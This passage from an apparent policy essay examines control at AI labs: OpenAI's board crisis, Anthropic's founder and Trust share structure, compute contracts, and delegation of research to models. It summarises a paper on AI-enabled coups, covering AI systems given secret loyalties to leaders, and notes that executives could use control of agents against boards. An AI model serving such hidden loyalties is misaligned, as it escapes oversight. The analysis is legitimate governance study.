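The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, supported much of this. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their powers but had moved quickly, and had not warned important parties, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond. The directors had not expected their decision to destabilise the company.

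Sutskever gave his account under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of persistent lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from Murati. Sutskever said that the process had been rushed and that the board was inexperienced. He also said he had not expected the staff to cheer, or to feel strongly either way.

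At Uber, by comparison, the main investors forced out Travis Kalanick, a co-founder and the chief executive, in June 2017 after months of public scandal and an outside inquiry into the company's culture. More than 1,000 of Uber's well over 10,000 employees signed a petition for his return, but he did not come back. The reasons for his removal were already public, the investors opposed him, and no company had offered to hire the entire staff.

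If Calder's board promised to buy the engineer's shares for $1.6 million whatever happened, she would be better off staying even if she expected everyone else to leave. Preparation would have changed the incentives for OpenAI's employees too. OpenAI's directors could have tried to secure the share sale before they acted, and could also have published their reasons.

Toner has given a reason why they did neither. In a 2024 interview she said the directors believed Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of their plans, so they told almost nobody. If she is right, the board prepared poorly partly because of his power over the company, and the two explanations overlap. But the directors had nothing left to hide from Altman by the Friday evening and could have published a fuller account then, so their silence over the weekend is hard to blame on him. The episode shows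 that a popular leader with a rich ally can defeat an unprepared board, but it doesn't show that Altman would have defeated a prepared one.

### Founder control in Anthropic's charter

A leader can also hold power through shares. Founders of technology companies often keep shares with extra votes when they sell stock to the public, and Anthropic has an unusual version of this arrangement.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock:

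| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

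Founder LLC holds the only Class F share and has seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often described as a co-founder, is not a member.

The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of seven drafts of Anthropic's filing, reports that the first confidential draft gave control to the Trust and that a later amendment added the founders' share. The lawyer recommends writing founder control into the charter before a company first sells shares to the public. Cloudflare's founders tried to add it seven years after their company's first public sale and ended up in court.

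According to Financial Express, each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it. If four founders support a resolution, three oppose it, and every other shareholder votes against it, the resolution passes by 50.1 per cent to 49.9. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that selling more Class A shares would not change this, because the founders' percentage is fixed.

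If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the other shares. If the other shares split 60 to 40, the Class F share does too, and ordinary shareholders decide the result. With seven founders and a yes-or-no question, this can happen only if a founder abstains or is absent. It is more likely with an even number of founders.

The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their voting power. Financial Express lists holdings that add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options and, for Dario Amodei, shares he can vote but may not own. That is roughly 9 per cent of the company at the value investors gave it when it listed. The founders would therefore bear only a small part of the loss if a decision lowered the company's value. This leaves them free to put safety ahead of profit, but also to protect a failing colleague.

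### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times about a September draft. Holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three, who initially include Dario and Daniela Amodei. The Class F share outvotes all the others, so a majority of the founders can choose all three.

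The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to work through the board. If the four directors they had elected refused to dismiss him, the trustees could replace them with four who would, and the new directors could outvote the other three.

thezvi reads Anthropic's public filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, and almost all of an employee's voting weight depends on how much stock she has pledged to charity. Before the filing, Fortune (2026) had reported on a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors held a power of termination.

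At OpenAI, the leader and the staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders and employees could defeat the Trust by voting, without resigning. A vote is more orderly and removes the danger that a dispute over one person destroys the company. But it also gives the people the Trust might want to restrain a lawful way to overrule the Trust, if enough of their staff agree.

When Anthropic's investors and customers asked in 2023 whether a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there, Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic had consulted about the Trust, told TheWrap in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could imagine a repeat. The 2026 share structure makes a surprise dismissal less likely, since the founders now have votes to fight it with, but doesn't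 rule one out, because four directors still make a majority.

### What happens as the founders leave

The founders' control has no expiry date, but it ends if their number stays below three for 90 days. According to The Straits Times, a founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by resigning, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". If the seven left one at a time and nobody replaced them, their control would end 90 days after the fifth departure.

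| Founders left | Votes needed to direct the Class F share | Can they split evenly? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 4 | Yes, 3–3 |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes, 2–2 |
| 3 | 2 | No |
| 2 | – | Founder control starts to end |

The founders' share still carries 50.1 per cent of the votes as founders leave, so fewer people hold the same power. When three founders remain, two of them can outvote every other shareholder.

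A founder who resigns in protest strengthens the colleagues she disagrees with. Suppose seven founders split four to three over whether to release a risky model, and the losing three are deciding whether to resign. If they stay, persuading just one of the other four would reverse the majority, but if they leave, that person would be outvoted three to one.

The same rule discourages the founders from leaving together. If the board dismissed Dario Amodei and four others left with him, only two would remain, and founder control would end unless the number rose again within 90 days. The founders would then lose their votes, though they would keep their fortunes. Altman gave up no comparable voting power when he agreed to join Microsoft, so Anthropic's founders have more to lose from threatening to leave than he did.

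The Straits Times' account includes "co-founders or their successors", so the arrangement could outlast the original seven if others take their places. Choosing successors would then matter almost as much as choosing directors, and people few outsiders have heard of could end up with 50.1 per cent of the vote.

According to thezvi, once the Class F share is gone, the employees' Class E shares expire too, and ordinary shareholders elect the directors whom the Trust does not. The Trust still elects the majority, and the founders and employees can no longer combine to overrule it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board also becomes staggered, with different directors coming up for election in different years. This slows anyone trying to take over a company by buying its shares.

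The Trust would then have more power than ever before, but it might not use that power to make AI safer. It looks to thezvi like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Trustees of that sort might be slower to act on a worrying test result than on an accounting scandal.

### The terms on which Anthropic listed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, three years and two days after OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. The price of $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78, valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026).

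Anthropic sold about 956 million shares at $83 each, raising roughly $79 billion before fees. Its founders sold about 24 million at the same price, for about $2 billion between them. WKNO's total of $107 billion also includes $26 billion in shares sold privately to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Each founder kept a stake worth more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

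Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", one in which a single holder has most of the votes, and exempts such companies from some of its rules. Financial Express reports that Anthropic expects to use one of these exemptions so that its nominating committee can include directors who are not independent. Its audit and pay committees are fully independent. The exemption matters less than it would at other companies because the Trust fills most of the board seats.

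The listing also changes what employees stand to lose in a crisis. Most holders must wait 180 days before they can sell freely, although directors, officers and certain employees can sell some shares from the first day and others in stages, according to The Legal 500. During those months, many employees, like OpenAI's staff in November 2023, have much of their wealth in shares they can't yet sell. A dismissal that halved the share price would hurt them badly and give them good reason to want it reversed. The pressure should ease as they sell and invest elsewhere.

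### One controller at SpaceX

SpaceX, which now includes the AI laboratory xAI, listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Before the merger with xAI, Elon Musk held about 79 per cent of SpaceX's votes and about 42 per cent of its equity, according to filings with the US communications regulator. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) places Anthropic's founders in the same tradition as Musk. The Straits Times notes, however, that SpaceX's listing concentrated power in one man, while Anthropic's spread it among seven people.

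A person with most of the votes can choose the directors, so no governing body has a usable right to dismiss him against his will. The four-step argument therefore fails at the start, and Musk does not need to threaten that the engineers will leave with him.

Musk stayed in charge of xAI while at least half of its founders left, which also shows that departures can have little effect on a leader's position when his control is secure. At Anthropic, four colleagues could turn the Class F vote against Dario Amodei. Musk faces no comparable check, though Anthropic's could be weak in practice because several people who have worked together for a decade may rarely disagree.

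Control by one person also makes succession a bigger problem. If Musk died or could no longer work, SpaceX would lose its chief executive and its controlling voter at once. If Anthropic lost any one founder, the other six would still direct the Class F share.

### When the need for willing staff is a safeguard

The staff's power to leave can threaten oversight, but it also limits what a leader can do. A chief executive who wanted to skip safety tests or hide a dangerous result would need staff to carry out the plan, and they could refuse, resign or tell somebody.

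In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google then said it would not renew the contract. Its board had not stopped the work. The objectors were a small fraction of Google's workforce, but they included people with skills the company wanted to keep.

Smaller protests achieve less. Two leaders of OpenAI's safety work resigned in May 2024, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products". TIME reported that Altman acknowledged the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic within the month, and OpenAI had lost someone who might have objected to later decisions.

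The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 was an attempt to influence the speed of AI development through public pressure. Such a letter is easy to sign and fairly easy for a company to accept in part. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will adopt the rest of the pacing agenda only if the whole industry does. A company's leader would have to take such a demand more seriously if he expected his best researchers to stop work rather than just sign a letter.

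Staff are also an unreliable safeguard because their financial interests can conflict with safety. OpenAI's employees showed more leverage than any other laboratory's workforce has, and they used it to restore a leader whom the directors had called untrustworthy. They may have been right about him, but they had seen little of the directors' evidence, and many stood to lose money if he did not return. Employees are most likely to act together when their principles and financial interests agree. They would find it much harder to support a safety measure that cost each of them half a million dollars, and no laboratory's workforce has yet faced that choice so plainly.

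*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that automation could remove this safeguard. People trying to seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to carry out orders, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. If AI systems could do the same work, only those systems would have to obey. The paper is mainly concerned with seizures of state power, and describes three dangers: leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves, someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems for its own use. Heads of laboratories are unusually well placed to do all three, because they influence how their models are trained and who may use them.

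The same reasoning applies to the more ordinary case of a chief executive and his staff. Suppose 95 per cent of Calder's employees walk out. If people do all the work, 5 per cent of it continues. If AI agents do 80 per cent of the work and need no help, 81 per cent continues, and the chief executive can ignore the walkout. But if an employee must check every piece of the agents' work, the few who remain can approve only a small part of it, and the walkout still disrupts the work.

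The argument therefore depends on how much human help the agents need, which can't be determined by counting them. Anthropic had between five and six agents running for each employee in August 2026, but a few hundred people could still be essential if only they can tell good research from bad. Automation could give those people more power for a while, because each refusal to work would leave more agents idle. It would weaken the staff as a whole only once agents could replace the people who check their work.

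Automation would also weaken the threat of mass resignation that defeated OpenAI's directors. If Calder's agents could do the laboratory's work without the staff, the board could dismiss the chief executive, lose every employee loyal to him and still have a working laboratory. This would work only if the board controlled the agents' instructions and permissions. If the chief executive controlled them, he could keep the laboratory running through a strike and shut it down if the board tried to dismiss him.

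## Lock-in to suppliers, contracts and internal systems

A laboratory can train a backup for its best engineer in a few months, but it may need years to leave a supplier or replace a system that every team uses. Such choices are often easy to change at first, but become hard to change because other people build on them.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people choose in turn between two technologies. Some prefer one and some the other, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns.

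Suppose Calder has two training systems, Anvil and Birch. Teams start work one at a time, and each keeps the system it picks. Teams that build language models get 10 points of value from Anvil and 5 from Birch, and teams that build image models get the reverse. Every team already using a system adds 2 points for the next one, because earlier users have fixed faults and written tools. An image team will therefore choose Anvil, the system it likes less, if

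5 + 2 × (teams on Anvil) > 10 + 2 × (teams on Birch)

That means Anvil's lead must exceed (10 − 5) ÷ 2, or 2.5 teams. In general, people abandon their preferred technology once its rival's lead is greater than the strength of their preference divided by the value each user adds. Once Anvil is three teams ahead, image teams join language teams in choosing it, so Birch never gains another user.

If each new team is equally likely to be of either kind, one system will eventually win, after nine choices on average, but nobody can predict which. One time in four, the first three teams are of the same kind, and their choices settle which system wins.

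The winner can also be the worse system. Say each user of Birch adds 3 points instead of 2, but three language teams happen to start first. The next image team gets 11 points from Anvil and 10 from Birch, so it picks Anvil, and so does everyone after it. By the thirteenth team, the choice looks like this:

| Thirteenth team | Anvil, with 12 users | Birch, with no users | Birch, if the other 12 had chosen it |
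|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 34 | 5 | 41 |
| Image | 29 | 10 | 46 |

Both kinds of team would be better off if everyone had chosen Birch, but no team gains by moving there alone.

Arthur's model assumes that people choose separately, as they do in a market, whereas Calder's head of engineering could order every team to move to Birch. The model shows how a laboratory might end up with Anvil, but it doesn't explain why managers stay with it.

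*Organizational Path Dependence* (2009), by the management scholars Jörg Sydow, Georg Schreyögg and Jochen Koch, describes three phases through which organizations become locked in. In the preformation phase, managers have many options, although past decisions influence them. An event, often a minor one, then starts the formation phase, in which a pattern reinforces itself. People find it easier to coordinate when they all work the same way, they get better at what they practise, and they adopt what they expect others to adopt. They also acquire other tools and routines that fit the first choice. In the lock-in phase, only small variations on the pattern remain possible.

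At Calder, the formation phase might begin when one team uses Anvil to meet a deadline. Managers then hire people who know Anvil, and the testing team designs its tools around Anvil's files. Five years later, the head of engineering, who could order a move to Birch, has built her career on Anvil. Sydow and colleagues stress that lock-in can come partly from habit and belief, so a manager with the authority to switch may never consider it.

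### When staying is the right decision

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that people are too quick to call an old choice a mistake. The standard example of such a mistake was the QWERTY keyboard, which had supposedly survived even though August Dvorak's layout was better. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was weak and that some of it came from tests in which Dvorak was involved.

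Liebowitz and Margolis developed the general argument in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). A choice that looks poor today may have been sensible given what people knew at the time, and may still be worth keeping if replacing it costs more than it would save. They count it as a real error only if a better option was available, people could have known about it, and changing was worth the cost. They expected such errors to be rare, because somebody could usually profit by correcting them.

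Their objection suggests a test for telling a system that is costly to leave from one that a laboratory keeps wrongly:

net gain from moving = monthly gain × months of use − cost of moving

Suppose replacing Anvil would cost Calder $30 million, however long it used the replacement, and save $1 million a month. If new chips will make Anvil and its replacement obsolete in two years, moving would save only $24 million, so Calder is right to stay. If Calder will need the system for four years, moving would save $48 million, so staying would cost Calder a net $18 million.

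A laboratory can repeat the mistake without noticing. If Calder's managers always look only two years ahead, they will reject the move every year. After ten years they will have given up $120 million in savings to avoid spending $30 million.

The test's result also depends on whose losses it counts. Suppose Anvil cannot record what AI agents do, and a $30 million replacement would save Calder $24 million and reduce the expected harm to outsiders by $20 million. The replacement is worth having overall, but Calder would lose $6 million by paying for it. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that somebody will correct the error for profit is much weaker here, because the outsiders are not Calder's customers and have no way to pay for the replacement.

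### Why a laboratory's own software is hard to replace

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the future work that a shortcut creates. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes the forms it takes in AI. Engineers can change the parts of ordinary software separately, as long as each part still works with the others. The paper uses the phrase "Changing Anything Changes Everything" to describe how a trained model mixes all its inputs together, so that altering one can change how much weight the model gives to every other.

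They also warn about undeclared consumers, people who use a system's output without telling its owners. Say Calder's safety team builds a filter that scores text for dangerous content, and the training team starts using the scores to choose training data without telling the safety team. When the safety team makes the filter stricter, the next model loses a tenth of its chemistry data and gets worse at chemistry. Finding out why may take weeks. Calder's managers may then become reluctant to let anyone change the filter, even to improve it.

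Glue code is software that moves data into and out of a general-purpose package. Sculley and colleagues estimate that it may make up 95 per cent or more of the code in a mature machine learning system. An engineer who replaces the package also has to rewrite the glue code, so the package's price is a poor guide to how much work switching will take.

Google's engineers were writing long before AI agents, about systems such as those that predict ad clicks. More recent first-hand accounts suggest that the problems persist, though not all of these accounts are evidence of lock-in. Calvin French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI for about a year and helped build its coding agent Codex, described the company's software in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). He wrote that the main back-end program had become something of a dumping ground, and he saw perhaps half a dozen libraries for tasks such as managing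 queues and running agents. In Arthur's model a single library would have won, but none had. This makes each library easier to abandon, but replacing all of them means finding and persuading the users of each.

Yi Tay left Google to co-found the start-up Reka, and described the change in *Training Great LLMs Entirely from Ground Zero in the Wilderness as a Startup* (2024). He had lost access to Google's internal tools and found that the code available outside was much worse. Some of the chip clusters that Reka rented failed every few hours. Reka's small team still trained capable models within about a year, so losing a mature platform made the work harder but did not prevent it. Agent platforms may be even easier to replace while they are new. Manus, which sells an AI agent, reported in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025) that it had rebuilt its framework four times.

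None of these accounts gives the cost of replacing a mature platform at a laboratory with thousands of staff. Coding agents should lower that cost, since much of the work is tedious rewriting. They are less likely to help with an undeclared consumer whose use of a system appears nowhere in the code.

### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Computing contracts are easier to measure than software, at least at Anthropic, which had to disclose them before selling shares. In an amended filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of this in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Earlier reports gave totals of $518 billion and $807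 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* says these use different methods and are not interchangeable.

The table gives the terms of five large contracts, as listed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The figure for Google is a later one from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

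| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
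| Broadcom (leased chips) | About $161.2 billion, before interest | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceX's AI business | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The Google and Amazon contracts contain what Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* calls a true-up. If Anthropic had used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would still have to pay the remaining $30 billion.

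According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be*, about 80 per cent of the $518 billion in commitments listed in a September draft of the filing either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. In the later figures, the contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom come to $437.4 billion, just under half of the new total. Anthropic is probably locked into more than the $437.4 billion, because it can leave some smaller contracts only in limited cases.

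The SpaceX agreements are the exception, although they have become less flexible. SpaceX's share filing, quoted in Willison (2026), described payments of $1.25 billion a month and a right for either side to end the agreements on 90 days' notice. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the payments were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month by October, and Anthropic could not give notice before January 2027. After that, leaving would mean paying for roughly three more months, or $9.3 billion at the full rate.

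SpaceX can also give notice, so the clause that protects Anthropic from lock-in exposes it to the sudden loss of a supplier. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, publicly accused Anthropic's Claude of being "misanthropic and evil" three months before the companies announced their first deal. But SpaceX would also lose a lot of revenue by leaving. It earned 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue from one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

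Amazon, Google and Microsoft also bring Anthropic many of its customers. Mint reports that 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud services. If Anthropic fell out with one of the three, it could therefore lose sales even if it rented replacement chips elsewhere.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially, so outsiders know its obligations mainly from announcements. By October 2025 it had announced a five-year, $300 billion partnership with Oracle and deals for six gigawatts of computing capacity from AMD and ten from Nvidia, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). A gigawatt measures the electrical power the chips draw. Outsiders can't tell from that figure what OpenAI would owe if it withdrew, so they can't add up these deals and compare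 them with Anthropic's.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows how the form of lock-in can change. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier in 2019. In January 2025 the two companies replaced that arrangement with a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI could get new capacity elsewhere only if Microsoft chose not to provide it. Microsoft gave up this right in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

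OpenAI became free to choose other suppliers, but it also took on a larger financial commitment to Microsoft. It became less dependent on Microsoft by the withdrawal test, since other companies could now supply more of its chips. But its promise to spend $250 billion is hard to keep unless it grows, which exclusivity had never required it to do.

### How fixed bills raise the cost of slowing down

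Most of Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitments. Kahn reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic says in the filing that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

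This matters when a laboratory wants to delay a model. Suppose Calder earns $100 million a month from customers who pay by use, and spends $40 million a month on chips and $60 million on everything else. Its testers ask for three more months to examine a new model. In the meantime, 30 per cent of Calder's business goes to competitors.

| | Chips Calder can hand back | Chips under a fixed contract |
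|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost per month | $30 million | $30 million |
| Saved on chips per month | $12 million | $0 |
| Net loss per month | $18 million | $30 million |
| Cost of a three-month delay | $54 million | $90 million |

The fixed contract adds $36 million to the cost of the delay because it prevents Calder from cutting its costs when its revenue falls. Calder owes the $40 million a month whether or not it releases the model, so the bill itself is no reason to hurry. The contract matters even more if money is short. With $75 million in reserve, Calder could afford the delay if it could return chips, but under the fixed contract it would run out of money in the third month.

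Anthropic's sales depend heavily on new models. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Some of its financing also becomes more expensive if revenue falls short. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion in notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments, at an interest rate of 9 per cent. The rate rises to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If it had issued all the notes, missing the conditions would add nearly $1.7 billion a year in interest. Amazon's offer of up to $15 billion in financing also depends on Anthropic reaching set levels of computing capacity.

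Anthropic is in no immediate danger of running out of money. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. That was nearly twice what it owed on these commitments over the following year, and its share sale then raised tens of billions more. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to beat nine times in ten. But the commitments rise to an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic could not meet them from sales at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion, or $68 billion a year.

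Unlike a delay in release, a pause in training would free chips for other uses. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool, and customers have wanted more capacity than it has. During a pause, it could use some of the idle chips to serve those customers and rent less short-term capacity, on which it spent $5 billion in the third quarter. A pause might therefore improve its finances for a few months and hurt them only when competitors released better models.

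The mechanism is plausible, but no laboratory has published records showing that a computing bill changed a safety decision. Such records might show executives citing a payment or a revenue condition when they overruled their testers. If a laboratory shortened its tests whenever a financing deadline approached, but took longer over models with similar results at other times, its contracts would be the most likely cause. To check this, outsiders would need the dates of the deadlines and the testers' original advice. OpenAI paused training in 2026 despite its large commitments, so such commitments don't make it impossible to stop, but we can't tell from the pauses whether OpenAI would have stopped sooner or for longer without those commitments.

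### What the remedies achieve

Anthropic uses four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. It has written software that divides work among them, partly to depend less on any one supplier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Using several suppliers helps with the withdrawal test. If Calder rented a quarter of its chips from each of four companies, it would lose only a quarter of its capacity when one failed. But four contracts with fixed payments of $10 million a month each would cost Calder the same $40 million a month as its present contract, so slowing down would be just as expensive.

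A lab with several suppliers can still depend on a single chip design. Anthropic's leases with Broadcom and its contract with Google both provide TPUs, so a design fault or a shortage of the chips could affect both. A ratings analyst told Fortune that TPUs are also harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer companies can use them.

Running one model on several kinds of chip creates extra engineering work. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One, on TPU servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to questions in English. Another, in the software that translates programs for TPUs, could make Claude miss the most probable next word. Engineers took longer to find the causes because the symptoms varied between platforms.

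Portable software makes it easier to switch chips, but it usually runs slower, because the fastest code is tailored to one chip. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. If portable code ran 5 per cent slower on everything, the lost capacity would be worth about $900 million a year. It would make more sense to use chip-specific code for the few operations that take most of the computing time and portable code for the rest. Sculley and colleagues recommend putting a common interface around outside packages, so that engineers can replace one without rewriting everything that uses it, and restricting access to a model's output so that every user has to register. Both would take Calder little work while its systems are new.

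Shorter contracts reduce the cost of slowing down more directly, but they are expensive. Rijo reports that Anthropic says in its filing that short-term capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. If the premium is 40 per cent, Calder saves money by committing in advance to any block of chips it has more than a 71 per cent chance of needing (1 ÷ 1.4) and renting the rest as required.

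A laboratory should include the possibility of a safety pause in this calculation. Suppose Calder has an 80 per cent chance of needing a block of capacity if it never pauses. If it puts the chance of a pause at 5 per cent, its chance of needing the block is 76 per cent, and it should commit. If it puts the chance of a pause at 15 per cent, its chance of needing the block falls to 68 per cent, and it should rent. A laboratory that ignores this possibility when it plans capacity will sign too many long contracts, which will make pausing more expensive than necessary.

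Suppliers have their own reason to insist on long contracts, since they borrow to build data centres and lenders want to know who will pay. Anthropic is trying to pay for chips and data centres separately through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases the chips itself and pays other companies to house and run them. It could then replace ageing chips without moving to a new data centre, but it also takes on leases that a cloud company would otherwise have held.

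Apart from the SpaceX agreement, Anthropic's large contracts allow it to leave mainly if the supplier fails to deliver or there is a default. None of the terms reported so far lets Anthropic suspend payments because a model has proved dangerous. A laboratory could ask for such a clause, perhaps one that lets it move six months of payments to the end of the contract. The supplier would charge for this and would want someone outside the laboratory to confirm the danger, since a company with too few customers would otherwise be tempted to claim that a model was dangerous to delay payments.

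## Dependence on the laboratory's own AI models

AI laboratories use a growing share of the chips they rent to run models that help build the next models. Rivals cannot hire these models away and suppliers cannot cancel them. But a laboratory may one day have reason to switch one off, perhaps because it has proved dangerous, and would then find out how much of the work its staff can still do.

### The three parts of Handoff

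Pistillo and colleagues use the word "Handoff" for the step-by-step delegation of AI research to agents inside a laboratory. They divide it into execution, review and decision-making. Execution is the research work itself, such as writing code, preparing training data and supplying the reward signal, the scores that steer a model towards good answers during training. Review means watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their plans and results. Decision-making means choosing what to research and approving steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or a release.

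Suppose Calder's new model makes too many arithmetic errors. If Ines asks an agent to find the cause, and the agent writes and runs the tests, she has delegated execution. If another agent checks the tests, she has also delegated review. She would have delegated the decisions only if an agent had chosen to investigate arithmetic and could approve a $2 million retraining run without asking anyone.

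Handoff is complete, in this sense, when no person directs, performs, reviews or authorises any of the research. Pistillo and colleagues judge that laboratories are close to delegating execution fully and have delegated decisions least. But delegating execution is enough to create dependence, because a laboratory whose staff make every decision still needs its models if the staff can no longer carry out those decisions themselves.

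### How much of the work the models do

Anthropic measures execution on a scale of automation levels that the research organisation Epoch AI developed, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

| Level | What the AI does | Example at Calder |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Ines finds and fixes a fault herself |
| AL1–AL2 | Gives lesser degrees of help | A model explains an error message to her |
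| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close direction | An agent writes the fix, and she decides what to test and joins the pieces together |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a general request | She asks for a fix, corrects the agent once and approves the result |
| AL5 | The whole task, including finding the problem and putting the solution into use | The agent notices the fault and repairs it without her |

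Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work (AL3 or above), so it collaborated on at least 64 per cent without leading it. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

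Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The result can also vary greatly with how tasks are weighted. Suppose agents lead 26 of Calder's 100 tasks, and each of those would take a person two hours, while each of the others would take ten. The agents lead 26 per cent of the tasks but less than 7 per cent of the work by time. Weighting probably doesn't fully explain a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

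Claude writes an even larger share of the code that Anthropic merges into its working software. The share was about 80 per cent in the spring, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and Pistillo and colleagues put it above 90 per cent in November. Anthropic also reported in *When AI builds itself* that each engineer was producing about eight times as much code as before, but warned that this overstated the true gain.

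Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, explains why it might. Besides writing code, engineers plan, discuss and interpret results. If each piece of code still needs as much of this other work, and that work goes no faster, output can grow at most by a factor of one divided by the share of time the other work originally took. An engineer who spent half her time on it could at most double her output. For an eightfold rise, it must have taken no more than an eighth of her time, which seems too little for a researcher. More probably, much of the additional code needs less thought or is worth less, for example because engineers now build tools they once wouldn't have bothered with.

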